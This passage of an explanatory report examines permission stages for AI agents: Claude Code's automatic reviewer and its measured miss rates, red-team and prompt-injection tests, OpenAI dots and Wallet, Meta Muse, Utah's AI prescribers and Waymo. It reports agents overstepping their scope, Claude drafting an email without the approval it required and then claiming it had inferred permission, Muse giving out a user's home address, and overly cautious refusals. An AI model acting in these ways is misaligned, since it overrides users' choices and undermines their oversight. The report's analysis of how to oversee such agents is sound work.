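2. Reading and ordinary file edits in the working folder go ahead. The first time Claude tries to read a file elsewhere, the user gets a prompt.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the automatic reviewer, including most shell commands and anything that uses the network.
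4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-step review. A model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. The model looks again only if it flags the action, and it then reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first step alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the full process blocked 0.4%.

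The automatic reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. Leaving out the files and pages keeps prompt injections from reaching the reviewer. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent before it continues if anything looks like an attempt to hijack it.

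This has a drawback. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks a job from a list, the reviewer has only the job's number, so it can't determine whose job it is.

The reviewer also has to decide what the user has agreed to. Anything the agent chooses is supposed to count as unauthorised until the user approves it, so a request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project) shouldn't permit a mass deletion. Anthropic tested this on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

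Users can set further boundaries in conversation. If a user tells Claude to wait for a review before deploying, the automatic reviewer should block any deployment until the user lifts the restriction. But this protection has the same weakness as Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that set the boundary, and recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

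After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. The pause is a kind of automatic demotion, but a single click reverses it, and someone who approves 97% of prompts will probably click quickly. In scripted runs, where no user is available to approve actions, Claude continues without running the blocked action.

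Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic's February study had counted such questions as an important form of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked them more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. So a user who turns on auto mode loses some of these pauses along with the permission prompts.

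### When the request leaves the limits unstated

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the reviewers in Claude Code and two other coding agents. The 128 tasks included cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, and many did not make clear whose jobs or files the agent could touch. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions its agent proposed outside the intended scope (54%) and blocked 19 of the 52 actions within it.

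This is much worse than an 89% catch rate, but the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous. Here, an ordinary deletion was wrong because the files belonged to a colleague, and the request hadn't said that colleagues' files were off limits. Across all three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read, so a careful person with the same information might have approved them too.

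When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the scope, Claude Code's reviewer missed 8% of the same 24 actions, down from 67% in a repeat test without it. It also blocked 2% of legitimate actions instead of 42%. The baseline varied, with the reviewer missing 13, 10 and 16 of the 24 actions in three separate rounds, but that variation is too small to explain the improvement. When the researchers reran the whole tasks with the scope stated, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

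A user may therefore benefit more from writing "only files I created, and only in this folder" than from having a better reviewer. However, the sentences in the study were complete and correct because the researchers derived them from the answer key. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up an inbox may not know all the limits they want until the agent crosses one.

The study also shows that a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. When Yang and colleagues used a stronger Claude model as the reviewer, it missed only one of the 24 actions. The model refused to answer every request that reached its second step, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of 224 legitimate actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for its experiment with the testers.

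### Tests by hired attackers

Anthropic also paid outside firms to look for weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British company that works on AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and Apollo tried again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built the attacks to find failures, so these rates don't measure how often the reviewer fails in normal use.

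In a separate test of prompt injection, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten attempts at a scenario always came out the same way, it would be 4.1%. Without auto mode, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could adapt to the model being tested might do better.

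### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March, and Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August. Anyone who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code could show them a one-time prompt to switch. More recent versions start in auto mode on every plan, though sessions start in manual mode for organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data.

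In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans, starting the following week. The change therefore affects people who don't write code. Anthropic's browser extension, for example, can click and type on websites, and its users choose between approving each action, automatic review and no review. Automatic review is the default in the side panel for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. On some websites, Claude must still ask before every action.

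Most new users now start with automatic review, which earlier users had to choose. The agent has no track record with these new users to justify starting there, and the software does not build one afterwards because its counts of blocked actions reset every session.

Anthropic bases its case for auto mode on its own tests, which serve as the provider's evidence in a prior. Auto mode outperformed the average tester, but whether it outperforms a particular user depends on how carefully that user reads. Someone who catches 95% of bad commands would let through 5 in 100, while auto mode would let through 11. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of how it built the feature that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

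### Weaknesses in Anthropic's comparison

The company had a commercial interest in the result and chose the commands it tested. The automatic reviewer's block rules describe clearly dangerous commands, so it probably does better on those than it would on subtler mistakes. The testers had none of their own code at risk. A developer whose own database was at risk might have caught more than their 13.6%, although higher stakes didn't stop experienced pilots from being complacent. The testers would have needed to do several times better to match auto mode on these commands, so the finding that auto mode caught more is more believable than the size of the gap.

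Anthropic's evidence from real use has a more serious flaw, because it covers only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each of these sessions. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The overall risk also depends on how many sessions get flagged.

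The comparison can't establish which mode causes less harm, because Anthropic didn't publish how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If the safety systems flagged 10 in every thousand manual sessions and 30 in every thousand auto sessions, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 0.63 harmful sessions per thousand, and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions would be 0.72, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Auto mode has the lower rate of harmful sessions only if its sessions are flagged less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

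Users also chose their own mode at the time, and may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes people doing this. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for much of his work but switches to checking each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review is safer.

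Anthropic likewise says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice helps only if the user reads more carefully than the testers did. Switching to manual review and clicking through as usual would lower the catch rate from 89% to roughly 14%.

All of these results come from coding, where mistakes are unusually easy to find and undo. A programmer can run tests, compare versions and restore an old one before anyone else is affected. Anthropic noted in February that people may be slower to stop approving each action in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Across the wider range of software in that study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, but the example given was emailing a customer, and sending email is routine for a personal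 agent.

Two customers in Vorwerck's article let Claude change software without asking but keep confirm-each for messages. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all the code he writes. When Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he switches auto mode off and checks each comment before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages a platform team at Garner Health, configured auto mode so that it won't approve Slack messages or emails. Both withhold the permission that a user with ten good drafts is thinking of granting, which is to send messages without confirmation.

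## OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse: permissions in consumer agents

With dots and Muse, people who have never configured a coding agent have to decide whether an agent may send something on their behalf. A new dot has its own computer in the cloud but can't open the user's accounts. It requests access to each tool when a task needs it. In OpenAI's examples, the dot then reads and prepares work by itself, but waits for approval before it sends an invoice or pays a shop. A user can therefore widen a dot's access several times in a day without giving it more autonomy.

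### From an empty computer to a connected mailbox

*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes the first few days with a dot named Puck. Puck started with access to only a virtual Linux computer. It couldn't use even the tools Voorhees had already connected to ChatGPT until he gave permission, so it asked for a tool when a task needed one. Voorhees found the requests natural and well paced, and said they let him get comfortable with expanding what Puck could do.

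His comfort grew within days of the launch on 29 September, so it was based on a short record. He could see from the requests which tool a task needed, but not how well Puck would use it.

Voorhees had to grant access to his own computer separately. A dot can use only one Mac at a time, and the user has to authorise each machine from that machine. Voorhees found this a nuisance when he was in a coffee shop and wanted Puck to update a script on a Mac mini elsewhere, because he first had to connect to the mini remotely and approve the dot there. But the rule also means that a hurried "yes" on a laptop doesn't give the dot access to the user's other computers.

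A new dot may still know a good deal about its user. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it starts with context from ChatGPT memory, which can include details from earlier chats. If someone has discussed an illness or a divorce with ChatGPT, their dot may know about it before they connect any account.

Users can connect more than 4,000 apps, including email, through plugins. Digital Matters' *How to Set Up a ChatGPT Dot* (2026), a walkthrough based partly on OpenAI's guide, tells users to review an app's permissions before connecting it. If the first job is a weekly inbox summary, it recommends connecting only email and leaving the user's own computer disconnected.

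That advice is sensible, but email alone may be enough for an attack, because the dot's cloud browser could send information out, which is the last of Willison's three ingredients.

The risk also grows faster than the number of apps. If a dot can read from and write to each app, two apps give it two routes for moving data, one in each direction. Five apps give it 20 routes, and ten give it 90. A user who connects ten apps approves each one separately and never sees a request that describes the 90 routes.

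The browser can be another way into an account. In October, a dot could not use the sign-ins saved in the user's own browser, because its cloud browser kept separate sessions. On 2 December, Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots could now sign in to websites with a password manager. If a user gives the email plugin view-only access and then lets the dot sign in to the same mailbox on the web, the plugin's limit does not apply to the web page, which has a "send" button.

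### What a dot does before it asks

Users give dots goals and define what the dots can do on their own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI combines general rules for action with Custom Rules, where users set their own preferences, and adds a separate check before a dot acts. Examples from OpenAI's announcements and the launch of its payment feature show what dots can usually do on their own.

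| Task | What the dot does first | What waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten invoice | Notices the omission and prepares the invoice | Sending it |
| A price cut on a recently bought TV | Notices the cut and checks the shop's price-match policy | Starting a refund request |
| A purchase | Helps the user find and order the items | Paying |

The invoice belonged to an early tester mentioned in Reynar's (2026) *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*. The TV example comes from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, in which a dot also spots an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out how different this is from letting the dot sign the user up with a new provider. The user loses a few minutes if the search is poor but may be tied to a new contract for a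 year.

Dots also look for work without being asked. They read connected apps between conversations, which OpenAI calls proactive research, and can run scheduled checks. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reported that a read-only limit applies. This stage gives the dot a lot of autonomy but restricted access. The dot chooses what to look at and when, using tools that can't change anything.

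The limit stops the dot from altering the user's files and messages. It doesn't reduce the dot's exposure to hostile text, and background reading may increase it. If a user receives 50 emails a day and would have asked the dot about five, reading them all exposes the dot to ten times as many messages, any of which could contain a prompt injection.

Custom Rules let users refine OpenAI's defaults, and Digital Matters recommends setting them before the first real task. The rule-writers in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask" and then approved the requests, so a Custom Rule is most useful for decisions the user can make in advance, such as "never email my clients". Yang and colleagues' tests of coding agents also suggest stating exactly what the rule covers.

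A user can easily test a rule. After telling the dot never to write to a particular address, the user could ask it to send a harmless message there from a second email account of their own. If the message goes out, the rule has failed. If it doesn't, the dot may have followed the instruction, so the user can't tell whether the separate check would have stopped the message.

The separate check does the same job as the automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, but a user would need to know its catch rate and false-alarm rate on consumer tasks to judge it. Auto mode often missed actions that broke an unstated limit, and many mistakes in personal email are of that kind, such as sending a polite and accurate message to the wrong relative.

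Users can pause a dot at any time with the pause button, much as Summer Yue used her Mac mini's keyboard to stop her agent. Closing a laptop may not stop the dot, since it runs in the cloud. A paused dot may still have access to connected apps, so users should check that separately.

### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots buy things for their users. It is a clear case of confirm-each. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, described the steps:

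1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what they allowed the agent to buy.
4. The payment network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, and the purchase goes through on that.

With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent and the shop never see the real card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet to combine this with a security check for every purchase.

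The token is issued only after the approval, so a dot that forgot or ignored an instruction to ask first would still have no token to pay with. Yue's instruction to wait had no such safeguard. However, the safeguard covers only purchases made through Wallet. If a dot has signed in to a shop that already stores the user's card, any protection has to come from the dot's other rules or from the shop.

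A face scan confirms who approved a purchase, but not that they read the screen. People who unlock their phones with their faces all day could approve a shopping basket as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. They may be more careful with purchases, though, because most people buy things far less often than a coding agent runs commands, and a dollar total is easier to judge than a line of code.

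A careful reader can easily catch a wrong quantity or an unexpected total on the screen. Other mistakes are harder to notice, because a phone case for last year's model may look right and a correct total doesn't show that another shop was cheaper. Cardholders keep their protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item, but an item can be unsuitable without being defective. Shops also still set their own return policies, so after the same error one user could mail the item back for a refund while another could lose the full price.

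### What evidence would lead to less approval

OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Users would set limits on spending, categories or time periods and approve purchases in advance instead of approving each one. Safeguards would include biometric checks and records of authorisation.

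Despite the word "entirely", this would be a move from confirm-each to acting within limits. The statement describes what would limit the damage from a bad purchase, but gives no failure rate, number of purchases or date that would trigger the change. OpenAI first limited Wallet to US subscribers on its Pro plan so that it could learn from real use. Less than three weeks later, it extended Wallet to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan, still requiring approval for each purchase.

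That extension gave more people access at the same permission stage but did not move anyone's agent to a higher one. OpenAI's reasons for widening access to dots themselves also had little to do with reliability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Ortiz that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. When OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers in December, it said efficiency improvements had made this possible.

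A single user's purchases would be a slow way to find out whether delegation is safe. The table compares how long one person who buys two things a week through a dot, and 10,000 such people together, would take to reach the number of clean runs from the earlier break-even calculation.

| Largest payment | Clean purchases needed | Time for one user | Time for 10,000 users together |
|---|---|---|---|
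| $20 | 191 | 1.8 years | Under 2 hours |
| $400 | about 3,800 | about 37 years | A day and a third |

OpenAI could therefore collect more purchase data in days than any one customer ever will. The pooled figures would be averages, and might fit someone who reorders printer ink much better than someone who buys parts for old cars. They would also come from purchases that people had reviewed. If users rejected 3% of baskets and caught 60% of the bad ones, 5% of all baskets would be bad, including 2% that users approved. To calculate this, OpenAI would need to estimate the share of bad baskets that users catch, perhaps from later returns and complaints.

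Some of those complaints would not be the agent's fault. OpenAI warns that websites may unintentionally block agents, and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases. Users have good reason to be annoyed by such a cancellation, but shouldn't count it as a bad choice by the dot.

### A list of activity is not a performance record

Voorhees's dot showed a "Recent Activity" list, and Wallet keeps a record of what the user authorised. These records help someone reconstruct what happened, but they don't provide a failure rate, because a list of completed tasks doesn't show which ones were wrong and an authorisation shows only that the user approved.

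In the requests for access that Voorhees described, Puck asked for a tool when a task needed it, whether the previous task had gone well or badly. According to OpenAI's help page, the user chooses what the dot does alone and reviews its work, so the user decides whether that review affects what the dot may do alone.

Voorhees noted that each user could have only one dot, with a single long conversation that the search function didn't cover. Reconstructing a record of approvals, corrections and rejections from that conversation would be tedious.

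Having only one dot also makes trials harder to separate from real work. A user can't let a second dot make mistakes in a copy of the mailbox while the first handles current mail. OpenAI plans to allow several dots. Until then, a user can at least run the trial before connecting anything else.

### Muse and the home address

In September 2026, *The Guardian* reported that Meta's Muse had given out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. Michael and Roesner cite the report as evidence that agents pose serious dangers.

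An agent that arranges a private sale has to exchange messages with strangers, and one of them will eventually ask where to collect the item. Permission to send messages doesn't settle whether the agent may answer that question. A hundred good replies about the price and condition of a sofa wouldn't settle it either, because they wouldn't test how the agent handles an address. A user who let the agent send messages unattended because of those replies would risk mistakes in a kind of message it hadn't been tested on.

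With confirm-each, the user would see the address before it was sent, provided they read the message. A rule against ever disclosing the address would be stricter but would prevent the buyer from collecting the item. It is probably best to let the agent discuss the item but require approval for any message containing an address or phone number. Disclosure can't be undone once the buyer has read the message, so a single failure of this kind is enough reason to revoke the permission.

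According to Voorhees, a Muse can also join a user's private network through Tailscale, software that securely links a person's devices over the internet. Dots could not do this at launch. Voorhees wanted the same for dots so that he would not have to authorise each Mac separately. This would also remove the pause at each new machine, so users should check which devices an agent will be able to reach before adding it to such a network.

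Other companies can also restrict these agents, even when the user and provider allow an action. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced a policy in November restricting agents' access, including through travel agencies.

OpenAI's approval rules don't apply to Muse, so someone who switches between the two products has to check the settings again. Before saving a card, a user could ask Muse to order something for a dollar or two and see whether it stops before paying. This test shows where Muse asks for approval, but not how often it makes bad choices.

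### Prompts, hidden approvals and permissions that stay behind

Other consumer agents have had settings that did not work as their labels suggested. Michael and Roesner tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026, so their findings predate both Muse and dots.

| Agent | How permissions worked | Problem they observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking |
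| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to folders and actions | The user could not revoke access to a folder once granted |
| ChatGPT | Approval for every action that had a permission setting | No way to approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without the approval that ordinary chat required |
| Codex | Prompts, with optional automatic review | Automatic review covered every tool in a session or none |

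Users mostly had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. Claude's hidden approval is the most troubling example, because the user had chosen to be asked. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why it had gone ahead, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool or revoking access to it. A user who kept a record under "Needs approval" could have missed some actions without knowing the record was incomplete.

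Automatic review could also make an agent more restrictive. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email they had written to resemble a common prompt injection, and it refused. This error is safer than an unrequested approval, but it still overrides the user's choice.

Agent mode is the most like a dot of the five, because both work through a browser in the cloud. OpenAI has since described rules, approvals and a separate check for dots, so the June result may no longer hold. A user can repeat the test by leaving the email plugin disconnected and asking the dot to summarize the inbox. The dot should have to ask for the plugin or a way to sign in.

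Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 systems, mostly from research papers, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve reduced the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from context. Eleven specified permissions formally, so that software can check them, and twelve enforced permissions deterministically, by fixed code or by asking the user. No system did all three.

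Most of the products offered some way to edit permissions later, despite the trouble with Cowork. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly did, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Two other systems updated their rules based on which actions the user allowed or denied. Users could not prevent or undo these updates, so a hasty approval could become a standing rule.

A staged approach needs revocation because demotion depends on it. In Cowork, new sessions started without the old permissions, but an earlier session kept its folder access when the user returned to that session. A dot has one continuing conversation, so the equivalent test is to disconnect an app and then ask the dot for something only that app could provide. Users who connected a Google account can also remove the agent's access in Google's settings, which works even if the menu in the agent's app is confusing.

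### Asking when a tool is needed, and asking after a record

If an agent asks for access only when a task requires it, the user can see what the access is for and can refuse without affecting anything beyond that task. An agent that manages the calendar well still doesn't get access to the bank account unless it needs it. Asking for everything during setup would give the agent permissions that it might never use but that an attacker could exploit.

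The timing also puts pressure on the user, because the task is half done and refusing may mean finishing it by hand. Well-paced prompts are less tiring than constant ones, but a request that feels natural is easier to accept. The user also has only the agent's word that the tool is necessary, and most people in the study by Wu and colleagues shared data they wrongly believed a task required.

The order of such requests depends on the tasks, so the risks don't rise gradually. An agent might ask for access to a calendar and then a bank login on the same afternoon, before it has a record with either. Without any past runs to judge by, the user can't rule out any failure rate.

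The agent can avoid that problem by asking for broader permission only after there is evidence that it is reliable. The user keeps reviewing a class of actions until the record supports a change, so the agent's convenience doesn't affect the timing. At 30 seconds each, the 59 clean replies needed for a 5% tolerance take only about half an hour to check. For someone who sends one such reply a day, though, that half hour is spread over two months, during which the agent keeps asking for approval.

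A strict version of this rule would keep an agent from ever getting access to a tool such as email, because the agent can't build a record with email without access to it. It could also lead to unnecessary grants if a good record became a reason to give the agent a tool it didn't need.

The two kinds of request suit different decisions. Need is a good reason to connect a mailbox for reading, provided the user accepts the risk of a leak and disconnects it when the need ends. It is a poor reason to let the agent send email without approval, because the task can wait for the user to approve the message. A dot can prepare an invoice, wait for approval and still finish the job, and each draft the user checks properly adds evidence about how reliable the next will be.

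## Stages set by regulators: Utah's AI prescribers and Waymo's freeway access

The user of a dot or a Muse decides when its record is good enough to stop approving each action. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes that decision for two AI systems that prescribe medicine in the state, and some of its requirements are public. The office can waive specific rules for a company for a limited time so the state can see how a product works in practice. Nolla Health uses a waiver to issue first prescriptions for acne, and Doctronic uses one to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions.

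### Nolla's three stages

Nolla began its one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. An adult with mild to moderate acne fills in a questionnaire and uses a phone to scan their face from five angles. The system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription within 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages.

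| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| Three | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | None given |

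ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different intervals, with daily reviews in stage two and a weekly sample in stage three. In both accounts, the first stage is confirm-each, with physicians confirming each prescription, and the later stages let the system act within limits. The system can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments. Patients who need other drugs see a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

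To move up a stage, Nolla must meet safety targets and get written approval from the state. The targets include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Because the stages have minimum lengths, stage three can't begin before 28 December, however quickly patients sign up.

### What the patient numbers can show

The upper bound for a clean record works for patients in the same way as for an agent's emails.

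| Clean cases | Point in the pilots | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | End of Nolla's stage one | 3.0% |
| 250 | End of Doctronic's phase one | 1.2% |
| 500 | End of Nolla's stage two | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | End of Doctronic's phase two | 0.24% |

These numbers seem reasonable for acne creams. If three patients in a hundred got the wrong cream, most would probably have sore skin or no improvement and could switch. But Doctronic's list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. Renewing one of these for someone who should have stopped taking it could be fatal, and a failure rate of 1.2% would mean 12 wrong renewals per thousand.

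Nolla doesn't need perfect agreement to move up, though. If the 95% target applies to the first 100 patients, it allows five disagreements, and the true disagreement rate could then be as high as 10.2%. A system with a true agreement rate of 94%, below the target, would pass about 44% of the time. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, but a system at exactly 96% would fail about 21% of the time. A hundred patients are too few to reliably tell these two systems apart, so the state has good reason to look at what the disagreements were about before giving approval.

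A single serious adverse event would block promotion, but this is a weak test for rare harm. If one patient in a thousand had a serious reaction, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none among 500.

Some harm may also appear after the stage has ended. If 100 patients join at an even pace over four weeks, they will have used their treatment for an average of two weeks when the stage ends. Irritation often appears by then, but acne treatments can take two or three months to work. Nolla's weekly patient check-ins could reveal later problems if the state keeps following the early patients.

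### How many renewals Doctronic's physicians check first

Accounts of Doctronic's pilot differ on how many renewals physicians must check at first. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, says they must check the first 250 in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title, requires physicians to check renewals for only the first 250 patients in total before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the prescriptions are sent, and then they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

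The contract's drug list covers at least nine classes. If each of the 250 patients renewed one drug and the classes were equally common, physicians would see about 28 cases per class. Even with no failures in those 28 cases, the failure rate for that class could be as high as 10%, compared with 1.2% after 250 cases with no failures. Patients won't divide so evenly in practice. If only five took blood thinners and all five renewals went well, the failure rate for those drugs could still be as high as 45%, however well the system did with allergy tablets.

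The contract lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set passing scores. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase one before it can start phase two. Reaching 250 patients is therefore not enough to advance, as it would be if a software counter promoted the agent automatically at that threshold. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the pilot.

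### One set of results, two agreement rates

In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 28% of cases, it declined to renew and passed the case to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and called the rest overly cautious. Overall, they agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases.

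When a physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician agreed with the AI. Doctronic would meet a 95% target like Nolla's if either physician's approval were enough, but not if only the first physician's opinion counted.

Counting a renewal as correct if either physician approves it allows for some disagreement between physicians, but it also makes failures harder to record. Suppose each physician independently objects to 80% of bad renewals. Both will object to only 64% of them, so the other 36% will count as correct. In Nolla's first stage, by contrast, both physicians must approve, so either can stop a bad prescription, and at the same rate they would together catch 96%. The actual figure may be lower, because both see the AI's choice before they judge it and may overlook the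 same mistake.

A user running a trial should likewise settle what counts as a failure before seeing the results.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious decisions. This could be an improvement, since needless caution mostly wastes patients' time. But those decisions made up about 9% of all cases, and the AI has no record of approving cases like them. Doctronic would be using its good results on clearer cases to justify renewals that the AI used to leave to a physician.

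All these figures come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with clinicians as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but ordinary patients' requests would be unlikely to expose them. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients.

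### Doctors' objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board said it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

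A count of correct renewals could easily miss that kind of harm. Each renewal may look right at the time, even though a physician who saw the patient would have changed the dose. To prevent this, the contract requires the AI to ask about side effects, effectiveness and overdue laboratory tests, and limits how many refills a patient can get without seeing a clinician.

The state refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that a physician was still approving every renewal and that it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. The first argument applies only to phase one, so it doesn't address objections to later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised one in May, warning that human review would become episodic instead of continuous.

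The office and the board have since set up a joint working group, and KSL reported that board members helped develop Nolla's pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed federal review before the launch.

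### Moving from every case to a sample

Once physicians stop reviewing every case, how much they can learn depends mainly on the number of cases they sample rather than the percentage. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample contains 100, and a sample with no errors gives an upper bound of 3.0% on that month's error rate. If Nolla issues only 100, the sample contains ten and the bound is 25.9%.

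Larger samples are also more likely to detect a sudden change. Suppose an update to the model raises the failure rate to 5%. A sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one failure, while a sample of ten would have only a 40% chance. Weekly sampling would reveal the problem sooner than monthly sampling. Reviewing every reported side effect also helps, but only with failures that patients notice.

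A personal agent may handle too few actions for a 10% sample to be useful. If it sends 40 emails a month, the user would read four. Reading 20 at random would take more time but would lower the bound to 13.9% if all 20 were fine.

Reviewing a sample afterwards works best when there is still time to limit the harm. A physician who spots a bad acne prescription can tell the patient to stop using it, but if a user finds an ill-judged email in last week's sample, they can only apologise and make the agent ask for approval again before sending that kind of message.

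### Waymo loses one kind of road

A regulator can withdraw permission for one class of action and leave the rest in place, as California did with Waymo's driverless taxis. On 11 November 2026, the state barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. A week later it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

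Waymo had built up to freeways in stages. It began carrying its own employees on them in January 2024 and the public in November 2025. It also had an extensive general safety record. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

That figure is weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway. Most of the miles were probably on city streets, and cars rarely encounter closures even on freeways. The measure also excludes incidents without injuries, so it would not have counted the one in November.

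Several cars made the same mistake because they run similar software. Software that misreads a closure on a freeway may also misread one on a city street, which makes it harder to justify restricting only freeway driving. The argument for doing so is that mistakes at freeway speeds can do far more harm, while a car in the city can usually stop more safely. For the same reason, a user might stop an agent's payments after a mistake but still let it suggest meeting times.

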